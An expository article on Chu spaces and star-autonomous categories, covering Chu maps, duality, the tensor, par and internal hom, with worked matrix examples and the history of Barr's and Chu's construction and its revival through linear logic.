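# The Chu construction and star-autonomous categories

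## What is a Chu space?

A Chu space consists of a set of points, a set of states, and a matrix that gives a value for each point and state. The name comes from Po-Hsiang Chu, who described the general construction behind it in 1979, in an appendix to a monograph by his teacher Michael Barr. Both worked in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Parente (2024) recounts in *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* that they used the construction to produce examples of star-autonomous categories, in which every object has a dual and the dual of the dual is the original object. The construction takes a category as input. When that input is the category of sets and functions, the output consists of matrices, which a reader can learn to use before learning any category theory.

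Here is a Chu space with three points and three states.

| | flies | has feathers | lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **robin** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **bat** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **platypus** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows of the table are the points and the columns are the states. Every entry belongs to a fixed value set K, which in this table is {0, 1}. Formally, a Chu space over K is a triple (A, r, X), where A is the set of points, X is the set of states, and r is a function that assigns an entry r(a, x) in K to each point a and state x. The letter A also denotes the whole space, just as one letter usually denotes both a group and its set of elements. The order of the rows and columns does not matter. Two rows may be equal, as may two columns, and either A or X may be infinite or empty.

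"State" is an odd word for a property such as having feathers, and the literature has no standard vocabulary. *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (Abramsky, 2009) calls the two sets objects and attributes. Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman, who rediscovered the same structure in the 1990s while studying the flow of information, called them tokens and types. The value set also varies. In Abramsky's main example, the rows are the states of a physical system, so "state" refers to a row here instead of a column. The columns are yes/no questions about the system, and each entry is the probability of a yes, so K is the interval from 0 to 1.

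A matrix of this kind can also describe an agent and its environment. In an example from Garrabrant's (2020) slides *Cartesian Frames*, the rows are the agent's options (carrying an umbrella or going without one), the columns are the environment's states (rain or sun), and the entries are the four possible worlds that result. Researchers who study agency encountered these matrices through this reading, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, state that their models of agents are exactly Chu spaces.

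### Chu maps

Let A = (A, r, X) and B = (B, s, Y) be two Chu spaces over the same K. A Chu map from A to B is a pair of functions. One of them, f, runs forward from the points of A to the points of B. The other, g, runs backward from the states of B to the states of A. Together they must satisfy

s(f(a), y) = r(a, g(y)) for every point a of A and every state y of B.

Many authors call such a pair a Chu transform. De Paiva and Pratt (2006) call the equation the adjointness condition in their *Preface* to a journal volume on the subject.

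The animal example shows why g runs backward, from the states of B to the states of A. Let B be a coarser table with two points, bird and mammal, and a single state, "feathered", whose entries are 1 for bird and 0 for mammal. Let f send the robin to bird, and the bat and the platypus to mammal. A column of B is a function from the points of B to K, and composing it with f gives a function on the points of A, whose value at each animal is the column's entry at the point where f sends that animal. The column "feathered" then gives 1 for the robin and 0 for the bat and the platypus. This is the column "has feathers" of A, so g must send "feathered" to "has feathers", and the pair (f, g) is a Chu map.

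Columns can't be carried forward along f in the same way. The column "flies" has a 1 for the bat and a 0 for the platypus, but f sends both animals to mammal, so the column doesn't determine a single value for mammal. It gives no value at all for a point of B outside the image of f. Columns can be carried backward because a column on B is a function on the points of B, and composing it with f gives a column on A.

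If both functions ran forward, with the condition r(a, x) = s(f(a), g(x)), a map could never send two points with different rows to the same point. When f(a) = f(a′), the right-hand side is the same for a and a′ at every x, so their rows must be equal. The sorting of animals into birds and mammals would then not count as a map.

The adjointness condition can therefore be met for a given f exactly when every column of B, pulled back along f, is already a column of A. The function g then sends each column of B to a column of A equal to its pullback. For example, adding the state "produces milk" to the coarse table, with 0 for bird and 1 for mammal, leaves f with no possible g, because the new column pulls back to 0, 1, 1, which is not a column in the table of animals. When the columns of A are all different, there is at most one g for each f. Pratt (1998), in the talk *Universal topology*,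 introduced Chu maps by analogy with topology, where a continuous function pulls open sets back to open sets.

### An example by hand

The 2×2 identity matrix over {0, 1} is a Chu space with two points and two states. We can label both the points and the states p and q, so that an entry is 1 exactly when its row and column have the same label.

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | 1 | 0 |
| **q** | 0 | 1 |

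There are four functions f from the points to themselves and four functions g from the states to themselves, so there are 16 pairs (f, g). To find which pairs are Chu maps, we only need to pull back both columns along each f. The table lists the entries of each pulled-back column from top to bottom.

| f | column p pulled back | column q pulled back | the g that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| p → p, q → q | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | p → p, q → q |
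| p → q, q → p | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | p → q, q → p |
| both to p | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | none |
| both to q | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | none |

Only two of the 16 pairs are Chu maps, the identity and the pair that swaps the two points and swaps the two states. With entries in {0, 1}, the adjointness condition becomes an "if and only if", which is how Parente states it. For the identity matrix, the condition is that f(a) = y if and only if a = g(y). Setting y = f(a) gives g(f(a)) = a, and setting a = g(y) gives f(g(y)) = y, so f and g are inverse bijections. The same argument applies to the identity matrix of any size n, which has n! Chu maps to itself out of n²ⁿ pairs (6 out of 729 for n = 3).

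The two constant functions failed because the columns 1, 1 and 0, 0 were missing. Supply them, and the matrix has two points and four states:

| | p | q | all | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **q** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix now contains every possible column of zeros and ones exactly once. Each of the four functions f therefore pulls every column back to a column of the matrix, and has exactly one partner g. There are now 4 × 256 = 1,024 pairs, of which four are Chu maps. The points of this larger matrix behave like the elements of a plain two-element set, since every function from the set to itself is allowed. When the only states are the columns of the identity matrix, f must send the two points to different points.

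### Composition and the dual

Chu maps compose. Suppose (f, g) goes from A to B and (f′, g′) goes from B to a third space C = (C, t, Z). On points, apply f and then f′. On states, start in Z, apply g′ to reach Y, and then apply g to reach X. The result is again a Chu map, because two uses of the adjointness condition give

t(f′(f(a)), z) = s(f(a), g′(z)) = r(a, g(g′(z))).

Every Chu space also has an identity map, which leaves all points and all states where they are.

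The dual of a Chu space A, written A*, swaps its points and states. If A = (A, r, X), then A* = (X, r*, A), where r*(x, a) = r(a, x), so r* is the transpose of r. In the dual of the table of animals, "flies", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" are the points, and the robin, the bat and the platypus are the states. Transposing twice returns the original matrix, so (A*)* is equal to A, not just isomorphic to it.

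Duality reverses Chu maps. Let (f, g) be a Chu map from A to B. The points of B* are the states of B, and g sends these to the states of A, which are the points of A*. So g can be the forward function of a map from B* to A*, with f as its backward function. This pair must satisfy r*(g(y), a) = s*(y, f(a)). Since r* and s* are the transposes of r and s, this is the same as r(a, g(y)) = s(f(a), y), which holds because (f, g) is a Chu map. Hence (g, f) is a Chu map from B* to A*, and every Chu map from B* to A* arises in this way from exactly one Chu map from A to B. In the example with animals, the reversed map sends "feathered" forward to "has feathers" and sends the robin back to bird.

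### Categories, opposites and functors

*Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (Abramsky and Tzevelekos, 2011) defines a category as a collection of objects and a collection of arrows, each running from one object to another. Two arrows compose when the first ends where the second starts, composition is associative, and each object has an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with others. The standard example is Set, whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions. Since Chu maps also have composition and identities, the Chu spaces over a fixed K, with Chu maps as arrows, form a category, Chu(Set, K).

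An arrow i from A to B is an isomorphism if it has an inverse, meaning an arrow j from B to A such that composing i and j in either order gives an identity. The isomorphisms in Set are the bijections. In Chu(Set, K) they are the pairs in which f and g are both bijections, so two Chu spaces are isomorphic when relabelling the rows and columns of one matrix gives the other. Both Chu maps from the identity matrix to itself are isomorphisms.

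The opposite of a category keeps the objects and reverses all the arrows. In the opposite of Set, written Setᵒᵖ, an arrow from Y to X is a function from X to Y. Set is not isomorphic to its opposite. The empty set has exactly one function to every set, and no other set has a function into it. An isomorphism would have to match the empty set with a one-element set, which receives exactly one function from every set. But a one-element set also has functions to every non-empty set, so the match fails. Chu(Set, K), by contrast, is isomorphic to its opposite by transposition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this briefly by checking that taking the dual reverses each Chu map, preserves identities, reverses the order of composition, and gives back the original when applied twice.

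Transposition is an example of a functor. A functor from one category to another sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, preserving sources, targets, composition and identities. Another functor sends each set X to the set Kˣ of all functions from X to K. It sends a function f from X to Y to the function from Kʸ to Kˣ that composes each function from Y to K with f. This is the function that pulls columns back along f. Because it runs in the opposite direction to f, the functor goes from Setᵒᵖ to Set.

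A functor is a full embedding when it sends different objects to different objects and the arrows between any two images correspond one to one with the arrows between the originals. The second category then contains a copy of the first. The inclusion of finite sets in all sets is a simple example. The *Chu construction* page of nLab, an online category theory reference, describes another, from Set to Chu(Set, {0, 1}). This functor sends each set to the Chu space that has the elements of the set as points and every possible column of zeros and ones as states. The matrix above with two points and four states is the image of the set {p, q}, and its four Chu maps to itself correspond to the four functions from {p, q} to itself.

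### Products, coproducts and pullbacks

The product of two sets X and Y is the set X × Y of pairs (x, y). It comes with projections to X and Y, and a function from any set Z to X × Y amounts to a function from Z to X together with a function from Z to Y. Category theorists define the product by this property because it involves only arrows and so makes sense in any category. Reversing the arrows gives the coproduct X + Y, where a function from X + Y to Z amounts to a function from X to Z together with a function from Y to Z. In Set, the coproduct is the disjoint union, which keeps separate copies of any elements the two sets share. If X has two elements and Y has three, the product has six and the coproduct has five. *Type theories in category theory* (2021) defines the coproduct as the product in the opposite category.

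The pullback of a function u from X to Z and a function v from Y to Z is the set of pairs (x, y) for which u(x) = v(y). The set of Chu maps from a Chu space A to a Chu space B is a pullback. Each function f from the points of A to the points of B gives a matrix with a row for every point a of A, a column for every state y of B, and entries s(f(a), y). Each function g from the states of B to the states of A gives a matrix of the same shape with entries r(a, g(y)). The Chu maps are the pairs (f, g) for which these two matrices are equal.

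For the 2×2 identity matrix one can list all the cases. Writing each matrix as its top row followed by its bottom row, the four functions f produce

- 10, 01
- 01, 10
- 10, 10
- 01, 01

and the four functions g produce

- 10, 01
- 01, 10
- 11, 00
- 00, 11

Two matrices appear in both lists, and they give the two Chu maps found earlier. The objects of the input category may not have elements to check one by one, so Chu's construction requires that category to have pullbacks, which collect the pairs that agree.

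### Currying and the tensor product

A function of two variables can take its inputs one at a time. If h is a function from A × B to C, fixing an element a of A gives a function from B to C. So h amounts to a function from A to the set of all functions from B to C. Logicians and programmers call converting between these two forms currying. For example, if A has two elements, B three and C two, there are 2⁶ = 64 functions from A × B to C. There are 2³ = 8 functions from B to C, so there are also 8² = 64 functions from A to the set of functions from B to C.

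The matrix of a Chu space is a function of two variables and can be curried in either one. Fixing a point gives a row, which is a function from states to K, and fixing a state gives a column, which is a function from points to K.

Currying outside Set requires two operations on a category. The first is a tensor product, written ⊗, which combines two objects into one object and two arrows into one arrow. It must be associative and commutative up to coherent isomorphisms, and it must have a unit object I such that I ⊗ A is isomorphic to A for every object A. A category with such an operation is called a symmetric monoidal category. Set is one, with the ordinary product as its tensor. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains that any one-element set serves as the unit and that the symmetry swaps (x, y) to (y, x).

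The second operation is the internal hom, written B ⊸ C, an object of the category that stands in for the collection of arrows from B to C. Currying ties it to the tensor product:

arrows from A ⊗ B to C correspond one to one with arrows from A to B ⊸ C,

and the correspondence must be compatible with composition. A symmetric monoidal category with an internal hom for every pair of objects is closed. In Set, B ⊸ C is simply the set of functions from B to C. The ordinary arrows from B to C can always be recovered from the internal hom, as *Aspects of Condensed Mathematics* (2025) points out, because they correspond to the arrows from I to B ⊸ C. In Set this is the remark that a function out of a one-element set picks out one element.

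The tensor product can differ from the product, as it does for abelian groups, which are sets with a commutative addition and a subtraction. Multiplication of integers takes a pair (m, n) to mn, and it respects addition in each variable separately. It does not respect addition of pairs, because it sends (1, 1) to 1 but sends (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2) to 4 rather than to 1 + 1 = 2. So multiplication is not an arrow of abelian groups out of the product of the integers with themselves. The tensor product of abelian groups turns functions that are additive in each variable into arrows, so multiplication is an arrow out of the tensor product of the integers with themselves. The internal hom is the group of additive functions from one group to another, added value by value. Currying multiplication sends each integer m to the function that multiplies by m.

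## What is a star-autonomous category, and why did Barr need more examples?

A Chu space has a dual because a matrix has a transpose. Most categories have no matrices to transpose, but in a closed category the internal hom can supply duals instead. Choose one object, written ⊥, and define the dual of every object A as the object of maps from A to ⊥:

A* = A ⊸ ⊥.

In the category of vector spaces, with ⊥ the field of scalars, A* is the usual dual space. Its elements are the linear functionals on A, or linear functions from A to ⊥.

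Each element a of A gives a map from A* to ⊥ that evaluates each function at a. Sending a to this map defines an arrow from A to A**, the dual of the dual. When objects have no elements, the same arrow can be built by currying. Uncurrying the identity arrow on A ⊸ ⊥ gives an evaluation arrow from (A ⊸ ⊥) ⊗ A to ⊥. Swapping the two factors and then currying gives an arrow from A to (A ⊸ ⊥) ⊸ ⊥, which is A**.

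The object ⊥ is a dualizing object if this canonical arrow is an isomorphism for every A. Barr's *∗-Autonomous categories and linear logic* (1999) defines a star-autonomous category as a closed symmetric monoidal category with a dualizing object. The star in the name comes from the notation A*. According to nLab's *star-autonomous category*, "autonomous" is an old word for "closed monoidal", and few people still use it in that sense.

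Set, with the ordinary product as its tensor, is not star-autonomous. Suppose ⊥ is a set with k elements. If k is at least 2 and A has one element, then A* has k elements and A** has kᵏ, which is at least 4. If k is 0 or 1 and A has two elements, then A** has only one. In both cases, the canonical arrow A → A** is not a bijection.

### Equivalent definitions

In a star-autonomous category,

arrows from A ⊗ B to C* correspond one to one with arrows from A to (B ⊗ C)*.

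Because C* is C ⊸ ⊥, an arrow from A ⊗ B to C* uncurries to an arrow from A ⊗ B ⊗ C to ⊥. Currying that arrow with B ⊗ C kept together gives an arrow from A to (B ⊗ C)*.

nLab also uses this correspondence as a definition. It starts from a symmetric monoidal category and a functor that sends each A to A* and reverses arrows. The arrows from A to B must correspond one to one with the arrows from B* to A*, and the correspondence displayed above must hold and be compatible with composition. This definition mentions neither an internal hom nor a dualizing object, so both have to be recovered.

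The dualizing object is ⊥ = I*, the dual of the tensor unit. Setting C = I in the correspondence shows that arrows from A to B* correspond to arrows from A ⊗ B to ⊥. Since the tensor is symmetric, they also correspond to arrows from B to A*. Arrows from A to B correspond to arrows from B* to A*, which by this symmetry correspond to arrows from A to B**. Since this holds naturally in A, B and B** are isomorphic. The internal hom is B ⊸ C = (B ⊗ C*)*. It satisfies the currying rule because arrows from A to B ⊸ C correspond to arrows from A ⊗ B to C**, which is isomorphic to C.

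Barr (1995), in *Non-symmetric ∗-autonomous categories*, proves four definitions equivalent without assuming that the tensor is commutative. Without commutativity, A** need not be isomorphic to A. In the commutative case, A** is always isomorphic to A but not always equal to it, although the two are equal for Chu spaces. De Paiva and Pratt report that Cockett, Hasegawa and Seely showed one can assume equality without significant loss of generality.

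The tensor can also be recovered from the internal hom. Currying inside the category gives an isomorphism between (A ⊗ B) ⊸ ⊥ and A ⊸ (B ⊸ ⊥), so (A ⊗ B)* ≅ A ⊸ B*. Taking duals of both sides gives

A ⊗ B ≅ (A ⊸ B*)*.

Barr (2000), in *On ∗-autonomous categories of topological vector spaces*, takes the right-hand side as the definition of the tensor and checks that currying still works. He needs two facts about the internal hom: X ⊸ Y is isomorphic to Y* ⊸ X*, and X ⊸ (Y ⊸ Z) is isomorphic to Y ⊸ (X ⊸ Z). Then

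(A ⊗ B) ⊸ C = (A ⊸ B*)* ⊸ C ≅ C* ⊸ (A ⊸ B*) ≅ A ⊸ (C* ⊸ B*) ≅ A ⊸ (B ⊸ C).

### Par

A star-autonomous category has a second multiplication, called par and written ⅋:

A ⅋ B = (A* ⊗ B*)*.

The formula has the same form as De Morgan's law, by which "a or b" is equivalent to "not (not-a and not-b)". The unit of par is ⊥, and the internal hom A ⊸ B is isomorphic to A* ⅋ B, as "a implies b" is equivalent to "not-a or b" in classical logic.

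The numbers from 0 to 1 give a simple example. They are the objects of a category with one arrow from x to y when x ≤ y, and none otherwise. The tensor x ⊗ y is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and its unit is 1. Since x ⊗ y ≤ z holds exactly when x ≤ 1 − y + z, the internal hom y ⊸ z is 1 − y + z, capped at 1. With 0 as the dualizing object, x* = 1 − x, so x** = x. The definition of par then gives x ⅋ y = x + y, again capped at 1. For x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, the tensor is 0.3 and par is 1.

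A star-autonomous category is called compact when its tensor and par coincide. Whether they do can depend on the choice of dualizing object. Take all the real numbers, ordered as before, with x ⊗ y = x + y. Then x ⊸ y = y − x, and any real number r can serve as ⊥, because x* = r − x and r − (r − x) = x. Par is r − ((r − x) + (r − y)) = x + y − r, which equals the tensor only when r = 0. This example comes from an online discussion, *Category Theory* (2023), in which Mike Shulman points out that star-autonomy is extra structure on a symmetric monoidal category, not a property of it.

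### Categories that satisfy the definition

Finite-dimensional vector spaces over a field form a compact star-autonomous category whose dualizing object is the field itself. If A has dimension n, a linear functional on A is given by a row of n scalars, so the dual space A* also has dimension n, and so does A**. The canonical arrow from A to A** is injective, and both spaces have the same dimension, so it is an isomorphism.

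The argument breaks down in infinite dimension. Let A be the space of sequences of numbers with only finitely many non-zero terms. Any sequence of numbers defines a functional on A, which multiplies the two sequences term by term and adds the products. So A* contains all sequences and has uncountable dimension, while A has countable dimension, and A** is larger still. Barr notes that the canonical arrow is an isomorphism exactly when the dimension is finite.

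The category of complete semilattices satisfies the definition, even though its objects can be infinite. A complete semilattice is a partially ordered set in which every subset has a greatest lower bound, and the arrows are the functions that preserve greatest lower bounds. The dualizing object is the two-element order 0 < 1. Suppose f is an arrow from a complete semilattice L to this object, and let x₀ be the greatest lower bound of the elements that f sends to 1. Then f(x₀) = 1, so f(x) = 1 exactly when x ≥ x₀. So each element x₀ of L gives one arrow, and there are no others. If L is a chain of three elements, the arrows are the columns of this matrix.

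| | x₀ = bottom | x₀ = middle | x₀ = top |
|---|---|---|---|
| **bottom** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **middle** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **top** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Set, there are eight functions from a three-element set to a two-element set, so the double dual has 2⁸ = 256 elements. Only three of the eight functions preserve greatest lower bounds. Raising x₀, the least element sent to 1, means fewer elements are sent to 1, so L* is L with its order reversed, and reversing the order again restores L. This category is not compact, even when restricted to finite semilattices.

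Sets form a star-autonomous category when the arrows are relations, though not when they are functions. An arrow from X to Y is then any subset of X × Y, and X × Y is both the tensor X ⊗ Y and the internal hom X ⊸ Y. Currying is immediate, since an arrow from X ⊗ Y to Z and an arrow from X to Y ⊸ Z are both subsets of X × Y × Z. A one-element set is a dualizing object, every set is its own dual, and the resulting category is compact.

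### Two near misses

The duality for finite abelian groups uses an infinite group, the circle group, which consists of the real numbers added modulo 1, with 1 as a full turn. Let ℤ/n be the integers added modulo n. An additive function from ℤ/n to the circle must send 1 to a multiple of 1/n of a turn, and that value determines the rest of the function. There are n such functions, and they form another copy of ℤ/n. More generally, the additive functions from a finite abelian group to the circle form a finite group of the same size, and doing this twice gives back the original group.

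No finite group D can replace the circle. Given any prime p that does not divide the number of elements of D, the only additive function from ℤ/p to D is zero, so the dual of ℤ/p has one element, and so does its double dual. The tensor unit is also missing, because it would have to be the infinite group of integers, whose dual is the circle. So a category can be isomorphic or equivalent to its opposite without containing an object that produces the duality. But if we fix a positive integer n and keep only the finite groups in which n times every element is zero, ℤ/n serves as both unit and dualizing object.

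Admitting infinite groups with a topology can bring the integers and the circle into the category. A locally compact abelian group is an abelian group with a Hausdorff topology in which the group operations are continuous and every point has a compact neighbourhood. The integers, the real line and the circle are examples. The dual A* of such a group A is the group of continuous additive functions from A to the circle. Pontryagin and van Kampen proved that the canonical arrow from A to A** is always an isomorphism. *Locally compact abelian groups* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2022) states this theorem and sketches a proof. The integers and the circle are each other's duals, and the real line is its own dual.

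The internal hom fails here. Let A be the group of integer sequences with finitely many non-zero terms, with the discrete topology. An additive function from A to the real line can send each of the infinitely many generators to any real number, so these functions form an infinite-dimensional vector space. In its usual topology, a neighbourhood of zero restricts only finitely many coordinates, so it contains whole lines and can't lie inside a compact set. The maps from A to the real line therefore form a topological group that isn't locally compact. Hoffmann and Spitzweck (2005), in *Homological algebra with locally compact abelian groups*, obtain a tensor product and an internal hom by imposing a smallness condition on the groups. The alternative is to admit larger groups and extend the duality to them so that it remains a duality.

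### Barr's first examples

Barr took this second course. In *The Chu Construction*, he recalls that he began a sabbatical at the ETH in Zürich in 1975, intending to study duality in some depth. He wanted single categories that were self-dual and had an internal hom, with the duality given by maps into one object, rather than dualities between two different categories, such as Boolean algebras and certain topological spaces. Complete semilattices already met his conditions, but each of the two categories of groups had only part of what he needed.

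By the end of the year Barr had a moderate number of examples, including a category of topological abelian groups that contained all the locally compact ones and kept the circle as dualizing object. Constructing this category was laborious. *A closed category of reflexive topological abelian groups* (Barr, 1977) split the basic groups into a compact or discrete part, a part made of copies of the real line, and a part made of copies of the integers or the circle. Defining a topology on the maps between two such groups took nine cases. Checking the currying rule for three groups involved 27 combinations, although symmetry and duality reduced them to a few. Barr built another example from topological vector spaces, again by methods specific to the case.

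While drafting his 1979 monograph, Barr grew concerned that he had an elaborate theory and very few examples. Apart from the semilattices, each example had needed its own difficult construction. He needed a general method for producing examples.

### Pairs of vector spaces

The method came from textbooks on topological vector spaces by Schaefer and Pietsch, which Barr read while working on that example. Both books used pairs, which consist of two vector spaces E and E′ and a function that assigns a number to each choice of an element of E and an element of E′, linearly in each. The elements of E′ act as functionals on E. An infinite-dimensional space can carry many topologies, and a pair specifies which functionals count as continuous without fixing a topology. Exchanging E and E′ gives the dual pair.

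Barr assumed that the idea was Grothendieck's, but later traced it to George Mackey's Harvard thesis. The American Institute of Physics gives the thesis's title as "The Subspaces of the Conjugate of an Abstract Linear Space" and names Marshall Stone as the adviser. The published version is Mackey (1945), *On infinite-dimensional linear spaces*. A year later, Mackey's *Note on a Theorem of Murray* restated the definition of a linear system as a vector space X together with a subspace L of the linear functionals on X. The system is regular if zero is the only vector on which every functional in L vanishes.

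Without regularity, taking duals can lose information. Let X be the plane, and let L contain only the multiples of the first coordinate. Every functional in L vanishes on the vector (0, 1). Treating vectors as functionals on L therefore identifies any two that differ by a multiple of (0, 1), so the double dual is a line with its functionals, not the plane. Barr's pairs avoid this because E and E′ are separate spaces linked by a pairing, so two different elements of E may pair identically with everything in E′. Mackey introduced pairs but did not make a category of them. Barr thinks Mackey may have meant the functionals to replace the topology, but later authors did not take up that idea.

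To make a star-autonomous category out of pairs, Barr needed an internal hom and a tensor, and he could guess the vectors of each. The vectors of E ⊸ F should be the maps of pairs from E to F, and the vectors of E ⊗ F should be the ordinary tensor product of the two spaces of vectors. He did not know what to use as functionals, but two identities that hold in any star-autonomous category determine them. Dualizing a pair exchanges its vectors and functionals, so E ⊗ F ≅ (E ⊸ F*)* implies that the functionals of E ⊗ F are the vectors of E ⊸ F*, which are the maps from E to F*. Similarly, E ⊸ F ≅ (E ⊗ F*)* implies that the functionals of E ⊸ F are the vectors of E ⊗ F*.

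This reasoning gave the only answer consistent with Barr's guesses, but it did not prove that the answer worked. It did work, and not just for vector spaces. The construction applies to any closed symmetric monoidal category with pullbacks, with any of its objects chosen as ⊥. By Barr's count, this increased the number of known star-autonomous categories from six to infinity. Barr gave the remaining unpleasant details to Chu, who needed a master's project. Chu completed the thesis in 1978, and it became the appendix to Barr's monograph. Some of Chu's proofs relied on a forthcoming theorem by Szabo about when diagrams of canonical arrows commute. Szabo's paper never appeared, and others later questioned its claims, but Barr describes two ways to do without the theorem.

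### Neglect and revival

Almost nobody used the new examples. Barr recalls that people at the time considered the construction purely formal, and he more or less forgot it himself. He did not compare the category of topological groups he had constructed directly with the one that Chu's construction produces from abelian groups and the circle. He later called this a mistake, and he returned to the comparison in the 1990s.

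Interest revived because of linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. A proof in linear logic must use each premise exactly once, so premises behave like resources that are used up. The multiplicative part of the logic has a conjunction ⊗, a disjunction ⅋ and a negation, and negating a formula twice gives back the original.

A star-autonomous category models this part of the logic if one reads objects as formulas and arrows as proofs. Tensor is then conjunction, par is disjunction, the dual is negation and the internal hom is implication. The tensor suits a logic of resources better than the ordinary product. Every set X has a function to X × X that sends x to (x, x), which amounts to using a premise twice, but a tensor product need not have such an arrow.

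Several people saw the connection at about the same time. De Paiva and Pratt recount that Barr, Robert Seely, Martin Hyland and Valeria de Paiva all spoke on modelling linear logic with star-autonomous categories at a conference in Boulder, Colorado, in the summer of 1987. The speakers added further structure for the part of the logic that allows a premise to be reused. Barr brought Girard a copy of the 1979 monograph. Logicians and computer scientists now read Chu's appendix, which gave them an easy source of models.

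Later work reversed the order of the definitions. Robin Cockett and Robert Seely took tensor and par as equally basic and dropped duality from the starting assumptions. A linearly distributive category, in their sense, has both multiplications, along with arrows such as

A ⊗ (B ⅋ C) → (A ⊗ B) ⅋ C.

Each of A, B and C occurs once on each side, so the arrow is consistent with the rule that premises can't be copied. The ordinary distributive law, which turns (A + B) × C into (A × C) + (B × C), has C twice on the right. In the example of the numbers from 0 to 1, the arrow is an inequality. For A = 0.5 and B = C = 0.8, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1, so there is no arrow back.

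A symmetric linearly distributive category may or may not have negation, which assigns to each object A an object A*, an arrow from A ⊗ A* to ⊥, and an arrow from I to A ⅋ A*. The two arrows must satisfy compatibility equations. In *Cartesian Linearly Distributive Categories*, Kudzman-Blais and Lemay (2026) restate Cockett and Seely's theorem that the symmetric linearly distributive categories with negation are exactly the star-autonomous categories.

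## How does the construction work, and why is the result star-autonomous?

Let V be a closed symmetric monoidal category with pullbacks, and let k be any object of V. Chu proved in 1979 that the category Chu(V, k) constructed from them is star-autonomous. The object k need not be dualizing in V. For example, Set has no dualizing object, but Chu(Set, K) is star-autonomous for every set K.

An object of Chu(V, k) consists of two objects A and X of V and an arrow r from A ⊗ X to k. When V is Set, r is a matrix with entries in k. A map from (A, r, X) to (B, s, Y) is a pair of arrows of V, f from A to B and g from Y to X, such that applying f and then s to A ⊗ Y gives the same arrow to k as applying g and then r. For matrices, this is the adjointness condition. The dual of (A, r, X) swaps A and X and composes r with the symmetry of the tensor, which for matrices means transposing.

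Composition and duality work as they do for matrices. All that remains is to find a tensor product compatible with the duality, which is easiest in Chu(Set, K).

### The tensor product of two matrices

Barr's reasoning about pairs of vector spaces applies to matrices too: for Chu spaces A = (A, r, X) and B = (B, s, Y), the states of A ⊗ B should be the Chu maps from A to B*. Such a map consists of a function u from A to Y and a function v from B to X. Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues (1999), in *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces*, write out the resulting definition:

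- the points of A ⊗ B are the pairs (a, b);
- the states are the pairs (u, v) for which s(b, u(a)) = r(a, v(b)) for all a and b;
- the entry at (a, b) and (u, v) is this common value.

A state of A ⊗ B is like a solved crossword. Its grid has a line across for each point of A and a line down for each point of B, with the common value in each cell. The line across at a is the column u(a) of B, and the line down at b is the column v(b) of A. So the columns of B are the words allowed across, and the columns of A are the words allowed down. If neither matrix has repeated columns, the grid determines u and v, and the states are the grids in which every line is an allowed word.

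Let E be the 2×2 identity matrix over {0, 1}. Its columns are 10 and 01, so every row and column of the grid must be 10 or 01. If the top row is 10, the bottom row must be 01, and vice versa, so there are two grids. One has a 1 where the row and column labels are the same, and the other has a 1 where they are different, so E ⊗ E is the following matrix.

| | same | different |
|---|---|---|
| **(p, p)** | 1 | 0 |
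| **(p, q)** | 0 | 1 |
| **(q, p)** | 0 | 1 |
| **(q, q)** | 1 | 0 |

Of the 16 pairs (u, v), two satisfy the agreement condition. The tensor has repeated rows, although E has none. In *The separated extensional Chu category*, Barr studies a variant that excludes such duplicates.

Now let S be the 2×4 matrix over {0, 1} that contains every possible column once. Any pair of bits is a column of S, so every row and column of a 2×2 grid is allowed. All 16 ways of filling the grid are therefore states of S ⊗ S, which is the 4×16 matrix that again contains every possible column once. S behaves like a two-element set, and S ⊗ S like a four-element set.

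### Par, the internal hom and the units

The definition A ⅋ B = (A* ⊗ B*)* exchanges the roles of points and states. The states of A ⅋ B are the pairs (x, y), and its points are the Chu maps from A* to B, each consisting of a function from X to B and a function from Y to A. Since E is its own transpose, E ⅋ E is the transpose of E ⊗ E.

| | (p, p) | (p, q) | (q, p) | (q, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
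| **same** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **different** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An isomorphism of Chu spaces requires a bijection between their points. E ⊗ E has four points and E ⅋ E has two, so the two multiplications differ and Chu(Set, {0, 1}) is not compact.

The gap is wider for S. A point of S ⅋ S would be a 4×4 grid in which every line, across or down, is a row of S, either 1010 or 0110. Both rows have 1 in third place and 0 in fourth place. The cell where the third line across meets the fourth line down is fourth reading across, so it must be 0, but third reading down, so it must be 1. No such grid exists, so S ⅋ S has 16 states and no points. There is therefore no Chu map from S ⊗ S to S ⅋ S, because S ⊗ S has four points and no function goes from a four-element set to the empty set.

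Some versions of linear logic include a rule called MIX, by which A ⊗ B implies A ⅋ B. Chu spaces don't obey MIX, because that would require a map from A ⊗ B to A ⅋ B for every A and B, and S rules that out. Devarajan and colleagues studied the multiplicative logic without units or MIX. They proved that its proofs, once put in a normal form that avoids lemmas, correspond one to one with the families of Chu maps over {0, 1} that respect every binary relation between Chu spaces.

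The two multiplications also differ in whether each side can depend on the other. A point of A ⊗ B is a point of A and a point of B, chosen separately. A point of A ⅋ B contains a function from states of A to points of B and a function from states of B to points of A, so each side can respond to the other. In *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions*, Hefford and Wilson (2025) use such a reading in physics, applying the Chu construction to pairs of an experimenter's intervention and the context around it. In their model, ⊗ forbids communication between two experimenters, while ⅋ permits it in any direction.

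The internal hom is A ⊸ B = (A ⊗ B*)*. Its points are the Chu maps (f, g) from A to B, and its states are the pairs (a, y), where a is a point of A and y is a state of B. The entry at (f, g) and (a, y) is s(f(a), y), which equals r(a, g(y)). So the points of E ⊸ E are the two Chu maps from E to itself, the identity and the swap, and its matrix is the 2×4 matrix above with the rows renamed.

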